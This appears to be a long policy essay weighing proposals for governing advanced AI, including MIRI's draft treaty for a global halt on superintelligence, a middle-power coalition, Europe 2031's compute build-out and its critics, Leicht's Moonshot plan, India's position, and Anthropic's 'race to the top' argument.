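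Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computation. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, better AI chips and training spread across many small sites. Each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough in their view for governments to follow what a good share of them are doing.

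Most present uses of AI would continue. People could still use existing chatbots, and companies could run them commercially on monitored chips. Researchers could develop systems for diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance general capabilities. Owners of gaming computers would notice no change. No one could recall the open-weight models already in circulation, though the limit on further training would restrict how much people could improve them.

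A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The other members could still act against it if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. It is hard to imagine the United States surrendering its data centres to an authority that China can veto, or China surrendering its own to one that the United States can veto, and one of the drafters has admitted to having little confidence in this part. Scher and colleagues mention a cruder safeguard that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips.

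### Why rivals might sign

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. In a separate essay, MIRI compares the agreement to wartime coalitions between enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and the Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

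In both cases, however, the enemy had already invaded another country. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is neither a clear nor an external threat, and relies on the threat becoming clearer in time. Scher acknowledges in his talk that AI has a far larger market than the weapons restrained by earlier treaties, and that people do not yet accept that it is dangerous. Governments would give up revenue now to prevent a harm that many of their advisers doubt will occur.

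The history of atomic weapons is a closer comparison than the Second World War. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that proposals for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles. It asks whether anyone could verify a ban and, if so, whether states would tolerate the monitoring required. It suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as a first step.

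MIRI also outlines a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together. The early steps require little sacrifice, and a government could take them without believing that superintelligence is near.

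The voting rule for challenge inspections weakens the final agreement. A member that suspects a secret site can request an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, lets its council block an inspection only with a three-quarters majority. If one superpower used its veto, the other would still have its own intelligence services and a right to all the technical body's data, and the veto itself would look suspicious, but inspectors could not enter the site.

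### Can a halt work with some countries outside?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not try to restrain others, the next developer would probably reach their level within a couple of years, and the lead would pass to whoever cared least about the danger.

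MIRI lists other problems with partial membership. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a few of the best might make a large difference there. A member could hide a forbidden project abroad. Companies in member states would lose business to foreign rivals not bound by the rules, and would lobby their governments to leave. If one country raced to build superintelligence, members who doubted that anyone could stop it might break the agreement and join the race.

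MIRI believes that an agreement can work without every country joining, because so few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American firms make most of the memory. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could withhold the chips, and the parts and machines needed to make them, from countries outside it. The chips those countries already own would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to help banned projects anywhere and offer AI researchers paid work on safer problems.

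Countries that joined the coalition would gain access to its computing clusters, and poorer countries would get help with the costs. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and impose sanctions on any of those countries that pursued superintelligence.

This answer works well if countries such as Brazil or even France stay out of the agreement, but it fails if the United States or China does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China about 15%. If all the other countries left the agreement, they would take only about a tenth of the hardware with them. China alone would take more than that, and it has its own chip industry.

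### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The second design is for a world in which the United States and China will not act. It comes from a group linked to Conjecture, a London AI company whose leaders campaign for a halt. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the group argues that middle powers have only a slim chance in a race to superintelligence and cannot individually force a superpower to stop. One strategy left to them, which the group calls Vassal's Wager, is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins and then respects their sovereignty.

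The group thinks an ally that relies on a superpower is making a bad bet. The superpower must win the race, keep control of the AI it builds, and avoid a ruinous war with its rival. If each had an independent 50% chance, the ally would come through one time in eight. Even then, it would have no recourse against anything the superpower chose to do.

Other analysts view alliance more favourably. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, regards the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States despite its dependence on American technology. It says that alignment can be the most rational choice for a state with urgent security threats or little technical capacity, though the junior partner suffers if its patron's priorities change. But Chatham House is considering AI similar to today's, where a neglected partner can still bargain. Forethought, an Oxford research organisation,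 expects American companies to build superintelligence. It advises democratic middle powers to help the United States beat China and to ask for access and safeguards in exchange. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the United States would need its allies' help before it had superintelligence and might not need them afterwards.

The Conjecture-linked group proposes an agreement among middle powers instead. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On present figures, the European Union, India and Japan together would meet both thresholds. Signatories would accept inspections and limits like those in the MIRI draft and try to push all other countries into accepting them.

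The signatories would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also define red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. As a non-member crossed more of these lines, the signatories would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally end all economic ties with it. They would act together so that the country could not retaliate against one of them alone. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defense.

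The drafters want such strong measures because they expect that a developer that automated all AI research would pull further ahead each month, until its government could dominate all others. Nuclear powers can deter one another indefinitely, but states that were behind in AI would have to act before the leader got that far. The drafters hope that as the coalition grows, each superpower will see that joining could badly damage its rival, and that the last holdout will give in.

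The obvious way for the United States to undermine the agreement is to win over its members one at a time. It could offer one government access to its best models, threaten another with tariffs and hint to a third that it might stop guaranteeing its defence. The European Union's negotiations for access to Mythos 5 showed that the United States has plenty to offer. One of the drafters calls this a good point and says the first version does not address it. The drafter suggests heavy penalties for defectors, but thinks the agreement ultimately depends on conviction, because a government that expects its country to be subjugated even in the best outcome of the race has little to gain from accepting such an offer.

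Conviction that strong would have to last through elections in a dozen or more countries, and the drawbacks would come before the benefits. The United States and China would both start outside the coalition, so its members would have to restrict the American and Chinese AI services that their own companies use.

Another weakness of the 20% tests is that they count money and people, when the coalition's power would come from chips. Having the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as members would matter more than several percentage points of world output, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security. Even if all three joined, the group itself concludes that a superpower cut off from foreign suppliers would probably have a domestic supply chain within a few years. The coalition could delay a superpower, but would have to win it over in that time.

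### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Both designs depend on limits to computation, which become less effective as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered chips could then train in a week a model that would now take them two years. Sudden advances are worse because they come without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was alone equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

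MIRI's reply is the ban on research and a technical body that can lower the limits immediately for thirty days while the Executive Council considers the change. How long the halt lasts depends on how well the ban works. If secret and accidental discoveries still cut the computation needed by a third each year, the limits would last about eleven years instead of four. For them to last thirty years, governments would have to hold efficiency gains below about 17% a year. The draft leaves some margin for error, because MIRI does not believe that a model at the 10²⁴ limit would be dangerous. But MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and it admits that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Lowering the limits far enough to compensate would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which MIRI rejects as morally undesirable.

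Hidden hardware is a more familiar problem. Clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find from their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000. At the efficiency they assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the threshold for banned training in 12 days and ten times that threshold in about four months. That is far from anything MIRI calls superintelligence, so a small hidden cluster would be seriously dangerous mainly if combined with secret progress in algorithms. Military data centres are a likelier hiding place than a warehouse, because the draft agreement allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites to make it acceptable to armed forces.

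MIRI argues that both problems are reasons to act quickly, because each year of delay adds chips to find and makes each chip more useful to anyone who cheats. Once a model already in use could do advanced AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that models had not obviously reached that stage. A government negotiating now would have to make that judgement again before relying on the draft.

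### Enforcement by force

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues believe that a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single failure of this kind. Their draft agreement therefore allows members to use not only sanctions but also sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities involved. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons, limit the damage to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

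The drafters cite operations against Iran and Iraq as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. In each case, strong states attacked a weaker one that could not strike back on a similar scale. A strike on a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power. If that power had not joined the agreement, it would not have promised to treat the strike as anything other than war.

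The legal claim is doubtful too. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act even when an attack is clearly about to begin. Both designs would extend the right further, to cover research.

MIRI replies that governments which understood the danger might attack AI projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and a dispute procedure give them something to try first. Katzke and Futerman's warning about great-power conflict supports this, because it means that going without a halt also risks war. The reply works fairly well for an agreement that both the United States and China have joined, because they would enforce it mainly against weaker states and could check on each other.

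It works much less well for the middle powers. Critics of that proposal say that a superpower expecting superintelligence within a few years would accept enormous economic losses to get it. The same drafter agrees that sanctions might then be insufficient, but says they could at least buy time for middle powers to prepare military deterrence, which the drafter thinks has a good chance of working. The group was less optimistic in its earlier analysis, where it concluded that a middle power's nuclear threats against AI development would be very unconvincing, because the red line would be vague and the only response to crossing it would be catastrophic.

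### The power of the enforcers

An organisation able to stop AI research everywhere would have a great deal of power. Under the MIRI draft, officials would inspect training data and code, monitor where certain researchers work and decide which lines of research are legal. An authoritarian government could use the same rules to watch its scientists or close a company it disliked.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the present course worse. They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. Narrow legal powers and shared control, they argue, would limit abuse. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it distant or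 impossible would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power they do not expect.

A separate complaint from other countries is that the United States and China, the two members of the Executive Council, could amend the agreement for everyone, while the rest could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of AI chips. States that resent relying on American and Chinese companies would have the American and Chinese governments deciding what they may train. MIRI defends the arrangement by saying that it reflects who has the technology and that a small council can act quickly. The Council could also admit states with special leverage over AI development. Countries that lack frontier developers would at least write the rules of the middle-power agreement.

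### What a halt would delay

A halt would also postpone any benefits from more capable AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and surrenders the American lead. They answer that existing models would remain in use and that specialised research in fields such as medicine could continue. But that research would suffer too, because the draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, which would keep computation more expensive for laboratories that use AI to search for new drugs.

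The length of the halt is harder to defend than the halt itself. The drafters think five years might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short. Before lifting the restrictions, they would want researchers to have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI, and experts to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be untrustworthy for the reasons researchers are investigating.

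If researchers can study only models below the limit, they may never learn whether their methods work on the systems that people fear. To address this, the draft suggests that the halt could end in a single, cautious, internationally monitored project, but that project would still have to take the step that the agreement was designed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

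## Building domestic capacity to avoid dependence

A government that expects no worldwide halt still has to decide where its own AI will come from. Most countries outside the United States and China get their best models from American companies. Advocates of domestic capacity think this is dangerous, and they argue in five steps:

1. Advanced AI will matter greatly to a country's wealth and security.
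2. A foreign company or its government can withdraw access to it.
3. A country that depends on foreign AI is open to coercion, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw access or worsen the terms.
4. A country without its own capacity cannot defend its own rules, because it has nothing to fall back on if suppliers leave rather than comply.
5. The country should therefore build.

Few people now doubt that a supplier can withdraw access, since the American government made Anthropic do so in June 2026. People disagree much more about how soon AI will transform economies, and whether the newest models will be worth much more than slightly older ones. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, treats large general-purpose models as infrastructure that many people can use at once for many kinds of work, so a country without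 access falls behind in all of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as even transformative technologies usually do. If they are right, a country that loses access to a model has more time to find another.

A supplier's ability to coerce a customer depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Open-weight models are an alternative, because nobody can recall parameters once a developer has published them. But Chatham House warns that relying on foreign open-weight models may still be a form of dependence, and a developer can stop publishing new ones.

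The claim about rules is also disputed. Daan Juijn, research director of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, says the EU's AI Act relies on American companies wanting to stay in the European market. He thinks they will have little reason to keep serving Europe if compute becomes scarce. His critics consider cutting off access to that market one of Europe's strongest threats.

Someone could accept the first four claims and still reject the conclusion, because building is not the only remedy for dependence. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* (April 2026) recommended keeping less capable models at home and importing the best ones under several separate deals. Leicht thought that building frontier models at all costs would waste time and money on a low-margin, winner-take-all business. *Against Comparative Advantage* replies with a historical example. Its author once helped decide that a British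 national model would be a poor use of public money, and now worries that such advice sounds like the World Bank's advice against a South Korean steel industry, which went on to succeed. However, one success is weak evidence about how often such ventures fail, and a steelworks, unlike a frontier model, does not become obsolete within a year or two.

### Europe 2031

Eight researchers, think-tank staff and investors, Juijn among them, published *Europe 2031* on 11 June 2026, the day before the American directive. It is a story about a European Commission official who cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open-weight model to lock organisations out of their computers and demand ransoms. The organisations that had switched early to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open-weight frontier models. In 2029 the United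 States rations the compute that runs its models, and most of Europe loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. By 2031 the United States is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch lithography company.

A paper co-written by Maximilian Negele, who researches AI governance at Oxford, concludes that Europe should try to become indispensable rather than self-sufficient. He explains the idea in a debate with a critic, which Jahangir (2026) transcribes in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* He separates competitiveness, meaning how much value a country's companies create, from sovereignty, which depends on whether someone else can take it all away. He thinks countries get sovereignty from mutual dependence. If Europe hosted a large part of the world's compute, it would have something to bargain with when Washington restricted a model.

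The group therefore wants tens of gigawatts of compute on European soil, mainly for inference. Juijn thinks Europe should assume it has already lost the competition to train the best language models. American companies would help build the data centres, on terms that kept the centres under European jurisdiction and guaranteed Europe access to frontier models. Governments would create special economic zones and issue permits faster.

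The other recommendations are meant to support this one. The Netherlands, Germany and France would form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea to bargain together. Labour law would follow the Danish model, which makes it easier to dismiss workers but gives them income support and retraining. Europe would invest in robotics and industrial AI, where the authors think it can still compete, and politicians would give voters a more hopeful account of what AI can do for them.

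Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* quantifies the main recommendation. It measures compute by the electrical power that AI data centres can draw, in gigawatts (GW).

| | 2026 | 2031 on present policy | 2031 if Europe meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | About 30 GW | About 370 GW | About 370 GW |
| Europe's share | About 5% | Slightly above 5% | 15% |
| Europe's compute | About 2 GW | Almost 21 GW | About 55 GW |

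The world total builds on a 2025 estimate by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, that AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. The European paper lowers this estimate because chipmakers have too few of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It expects growth to slow from a factor of about 2.2 a year now to 1.25 by 2031. As a check, it calculates that about 700 machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if all their capacity were used for them. Using half that capacity for AI would yield 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the paper forecasts.

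The European figure is less certain. It adds up existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and assumes that companies will build most of them. The paper acknowledges that some may never open and that others are not yet public.

The target also assumes that chip factories are already working close to their limit. If so, Europe could gain compute only by attracting chips that would have gone elsewhere. The authors expect most of them to come from the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points from just under 70%. China would lose about 1.5 points, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would lose a little.

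Europe 2031 says its authors took no money from the AI industry. The Arq Foundation paid for a website and translation, and most of them worked in their free time. But the *About* page says that members of the group have invested in leading European AI companies, which could gain from the energy, capital and labour reforms the paper recommends. The paper also credits Leicht with heavily shaping its story, so it and his own work are not independent of each other.

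### The Moonshot

Europe 2031's plan would leave the best models in American hands. *The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote days after the directive, describes what other democracies would need to do to train their own. He argues that governments would have to pay, because private investors there could not raise enough money and would see little profit in owning the second-best model. Even Elon Musk's xAI now rents some of its compute to Anthropic.

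According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Without delay, that averages $125 billion a year, whereas Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match their spending. Leicht's project would not have to, because some of that money goes on data centres that serve millions of customers. But his estimate assumes that a new organisation could catch up with rivals that have years of experience and are still improving.

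No single country could afford the project or withstand the American pressure that Leicht expects. Washington might threaten a member's trade or security as well as its supply of AI. He considers what each country could bring:

- Europe has the largest economy and tax base but no frontier laboratory.
- Britain and Canada have skilled researchers.
- Japan and South Korea make important parts of the semiconductor supply chain.
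- Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres.

He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to the United States. That leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders.

As with the proposed middle-power treaty, Washington would try to lure members away, for example by offering Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. To counter this, Leicht proposes a binding commitment under which members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. This would make leaving expensive but joining harder, because a government would have to commit the money before anyone knew whether the model would work.

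Leicht says that readers can take the essay as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that the project is too demanding ever to happen. He still prefers that allies supply the American industry with components, manufacturing and data centres in return for access. He also thinks doing nothing is dangerous, and told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that most countries without frontier models will by default take on the risks of AI and get few of its benefits.

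guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, worries that so daunting an estimate will lead governments to give up. The essay proposes that middle powers first form a coalition to pool the things the AI industry needs from them, and bargain with these for access to American models. If that failed, the same coalition could build its own. Both strategies could collapse in the same way, with Washington picking off members one by one, so the cheaper one would test whether the coalition could survive.

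Bargaining before building would be sensible if delay did little harm, but Leicht estimates that two years of bargaining would raise the price of a later project from $500 billion to about $900 billion. The coalition would also start from further behind, having already used its best threats on a deal that failed.

### India's case for carrying on

Despite calls to slow frontier AI, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology says there is no reason to pause research because the country is not at the frontier, Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026). Much Indian work is on applications and on models for domestic needs. The ministry does not dismiss the safety concerns and is tightening the rules on how quickly and in what detail companies must report AI-related security incidents.

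The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national programme, has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. Sarvam, an Indian developer, has models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other projects cover speech, video generation, healthcare and Indian languages. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects, recruited 15 companies to provide compute and allocated 9.3 million hours on GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models.

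The allocation is smaller than it sounds, equal to about 1,060 processors running for a year at 8,760 hours each. Japan's planned Noetra cluster could supply the same number of hours in two weeks. The comparison is rough because processors differ in speed, but a programme of this size is clearly not competing with the American laboratories.

The ministry's argument therefore works well against proposals to slow development of the most capable models. If the danger comes from those models, slowing India's would do little for safety and would prolong its dependence. The argument works less well against the MIRI draft, which would limit training everywhere. Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model, which would be larger than DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the draft's training limit. The argument also weakens as India catches up, because it depends on India being behind.

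Two Indian businessmen give different reasons to continue. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, calls AI a "weapon system" and wants India to speed up development so it can defend itself against attackers who use AI. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely. He would fund basic research across many fields rather than spend tens of billions on frontier models. Both run businesses that could benefit, and the Mission has selected Sarvam's models for support.

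Kumar's argument supports access to frontier models at least as much as it supports building Indian models. In the July tests by British and American evaluators, the best closed models were far better than the open-weight Kimi K3 at exploiting browser flaws. A defender who relied on weaker models might miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker could find. India would need its own capacity in case it lost access to frontier models, and some AI companies have already restricted access there.

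### The objection that Europe 2031 is a bet

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, has written the fullest reply to Europe 2031. She too is frustrated with European policy, but she calls the scenario a bet because its recommendations make sense only if several uncertain things all turn out to be true. AI must transform economies within years. The leading models must stay well ahead of the rest, enrich their owners, and be worth more to the countries that use them than those countries pay. Europe must also be able to succeed in robotics, where Amazon already operates over a million machines and invests in start-ups.

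Her best evidence is that new frontier capabilities have tended to appear in other models within months. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap has shrunk from as much as one to two years in 2023 and 2024 to an average of three to four months. She says this trend would have to break for a lead to last, perhaps because AI begins to speed up its own development. Some developers expect that to happen. The July tests also show that models with similar average scores can differ greatly on a particular task, so the average gap does not show how much a country would lose without the best model.

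If models become interchangeable, their price will fall towards the cost of running them, and Europe would be paying heavily to secure something cheap. Negele replies that compute would still matter, because it limits how much any country can use AI. Kaltheuner accepts that the profits would move to the owners of compute. But under the plan, American companies would own much of it, and she expects them to charge Europe accordingly.

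Kaltheuner also objects to the scale. Running continuously, 55 GW of data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. That comparison starts from Europe's present 2 GW, but the paper forecasts that Europe will reach almost 21 GW anyway, so its policy would be responsible for about 34 GW, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours. That is still an enormous demand on a continent where power is already expensive and grids are crowded.

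It is unclear who would pay. Negele told Kaltheuner that the group does not recommend spending public funds or pensions on compute, and wants to attract investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. But the group's published recommendations call for "public and private capital at a scale Europe has not attempted in peacetime" for energy, semiconductors and data centres. Negele stresses that he speaks only for himself, and the eight authors may not agree. Whoever provides the capital, Kaltheuner expects American companies to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as they do in American states that compete for data centres.

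Negele admits that the scenario depends on assumptions, and says governments should prepare for several possible futures, including unlikely ones. An unlikely disaster can justify spending, as it does when people insure their houses. But Europe can't decide how much to spend by considering only the future in which it spent too little. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun illustrates this with a scenario in which Europe borrows to subsidise American data centres, many of them stand idle after the AI market crashes, and Washington cuts off the rest during a conflict over Greenland. His scenario is no better supported than the original, but a government choosing the build-out would have to plan for both.

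### Competing on useful adoption

Other critics argue that Europe doesn't need the best models. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, compares a frontier model to a Ferrari. Someone trying to improve transport in Paris would have no use for one and would do better with cargo bikes, minibuses and good public transport. He argues that last year's models can do most of what companies and governments need, so Europe should stop chasing the frontier and compete to get the most economic and social value from AI, often with open-weight models.

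Caudron, who advises companies and governments on digital strategy, is persuasive about ordinary office work. An office that translates letters or summarises meetings may gain nothing from a more powerful model. But his comparison of AI models to buses and Ferraris leaves out tasks where someone is working against the user. A hospital's software becomes less safe when attackers get better tools. Europe 2031 depicts this danger in a fictional ransomware episode. Caudron's approach would be stronger if Europe used cheap models for most work and negotiated access to the best ones for cyber defence.

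He also dismisses the fear that a superpower will use AI to dominate others, arguing that none could do so without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an all-out attack, but a supplier can apply pressure in smaller ways, such as raising a price or giving one ally access a few months before another.

Kaltheuner, who also opposes a race for the frontier, wants governments to shape the market instead. They could require AI systems to work together so that customers can switch between them, and use public purchasing to create demand for alternatives. European cloud companies now have too little demand for large open-weight models to justify buying the necessary chips, but they cannot attract customers without those chips. Public contracts could supply the missing demand. She suggests that Europe could also train smaller models or adapt open-weight ones, but does not recommend any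 single approach.

This programme costs less if AI turns out to be ordinary, and the skills and competition would be useful in any case. But it needs good open-weight models to remain available. Kaltheuner thinks China is unlikely to ban them because they help it spread its technology abroad. Negele says that China has already begun restricting access to some of them. Existing models would stay in circulation after a ban, but they would fall behind if frontier models kept improving quickly.

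### American data centres on European soil

Critics of Europe 2031 agree most in objecting to its plan to work with American cloud companies. Von Thun notes that these companies already control 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure. He argues that giving them more would increase Washington's leverage over Europe rather than Europe's over Washington. Caudron calls guaranteed access a paradox, because American law applies to American companies wherever they put their machines. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), the European Commission similarly says that the "sovereign cloud" services American companies sell do not prevent foreign laws from reaching European data or a supplier from disrupting the service.

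Kaltheuner sees a further problem in the story, where Washington rations compute in 2029 and treats the decision as routine management of a shortage. She doubts that any legal guarantee would survive such a shortage, because Washington would honor it only while doing so required no sacrifice. She also points out that members of the proposed coalition would be competing with Europe for the same scarce chips while trying to bargain alongside it.

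Juijn defends the plan as a temporary solution. He would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power, but thinks that is no longer realistic because few European companies can build on the necessary scale. The Commission expects its data centre expansion to need €200 billion by 2036, which he says the large American cloud companies spend in a quarter. He told Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its soil.

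How strong this threat is depends on who uses them. If they mainly served Europeans, switching them off would hurt Europe. If American companies relied on them to serve customers at home or to train their next models, the threat would be serious, especially during a shortage. The plan is mainly to run inference for European demand, so the first case seems more likely unless governments insist on something else.

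Having the processors in Europe still has some value. The US government could order a company to withdraw its models, but could not quickly remove the hardware. A European government that took control of the data centres might be able to run open-weight models there, and Kaltheuner concedes that the hardware could in principle do this. That would be a drastic step, and it would require spare parts and European engineers able to operate the systems. But Europe would not have this option if the processors were in Virginia.

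The plan would therefore make a sudden loss of compute less likely to be permanent. It would do much less to secure access to the best models, because their developers could still switch them off. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that partnerships with American companies would create a "false sense of security". He would rather build on Europe's strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

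### The effect on regulation

A country that competes to attract data centres has a reason to relax its rules. Sarah, a doctoral researcher who criticised the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, fears that Europe would weaken its environmental and labour standards, and perhaps its AI laws too. She says this is a general worry about how companies use competitiveness arguments, and that she has not researched it in detail.

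A commenter on her post adds that American companies and the Trump administration are already pressing Europe to deregulate AI, so the plan would give them much of what they want. Another replies that speeding up permits for data centres is different from loosening rules on AI models. A government could approve a power connection in months and still require the developer to test its models for danger. Keeping the two separate would be harder if a company made looser AI rules a condition of its investment, because Europe would be depending on that investment for its leverage.

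The plan openly includes easier dismissals and faster permits. Von Thun objects that European workers fought hard for the protections they would lose. Its authors answer that trying to preserve every job would lose many of them to foreign competitors that adopt AI faster. They want the state to compensate workers, so the fairness of the change depends partly on whether governments actually pay for retraining and income support.

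Kaltheuner is more concerned about how Europe would make these decisions. Special zones, emergency spending and accelerated permits give governments more power and the public less time to object. Many Europeans already dislike AI, and she thinks that if leaders overrode them and the investment failed, people would lose more trust in democratic institutions. Negele agrees that politicians have been reluctant to explain hard choices to voters. He compares the data centres to the railways of the Industrial Revolution, which many people hated at first and later took for granted. The comparison depends on the data centres proving as useful as the railways did.

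### Why the authors left out loss of control

Europe 2031 says little about AI escaping human control, but a note published with the story says there is a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong through misuse, extreme concentration of power or a failure to align it with human values. The note adds that the worst cases could include human extinction.

They say they left these dangers out deliberately, because Europe needs to keep its agency and leverage to do anything, including reduce the risks of AI. They also believe that a stronger Europe would make the arrival of advanced AI safer, and support the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Negele adds that the group argued over whether to include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but decided that the story would work better with a single theme.

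Concern about dependence often leaves less attention for catastrophic risk. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that discussions of AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies rarely focus on large shared dangers, which people tend to see as remote or less urgent than access. The June directive strengthened this tendency. The dispute was about a model that might be dangerous, but most of the international reaction was about American control.

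Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says Europe should not copy the American approach, because of its consequences for safety. Sarah objects that the authors treat competition as inevitable and assume that new data centres will not speed up dangerous AI. The compute forecast partly supports the assumption about data centres. If chip production is the bottleneck, a European data centre uses processors that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the world total stays the same. The authors acknowledge that faster construction in Europe could bring some compute into use earlier, but they are unsure even of the direction of the effect.

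The same defence does not apply to *The Moonshot*, because Leicht's coalition would train a new frontier model and so add another competitor to the race. To support the plan, a government that feared superintelligence would need to believe that its own project would be unusually careful or would help it persuade others to slow down.

Europe 2031 identifies timing as the difficulty. It expects most of the additional compute to come into service in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026. If AI becomes uncontrollable before then, the leverage from that compute will come too late to prevent it. The paper's proposed coalition of middle powers could start sooner, and the paper suggests that mediating between the United States and China might be the coalition's most important role.

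## Building AI carefully in order to influence how others build it

Anthropic is the longest-running test of whether adding a careful competitor makes the AI race safer. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they believed it would. Other developers make parts of the same argument, but Anthropic has made it most fully, mainly in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and the company both benefit if people accept the argument, so his account of their record needs checking against other evidence.

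### The race to the top

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that powerful AI will arrive even if one developer abstains, because many companies and countries can build it. He thinks developers can change the chance of disaster through how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company at the frontier can learn to do these things and show others how. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if careful people refused to build AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would end up with it.

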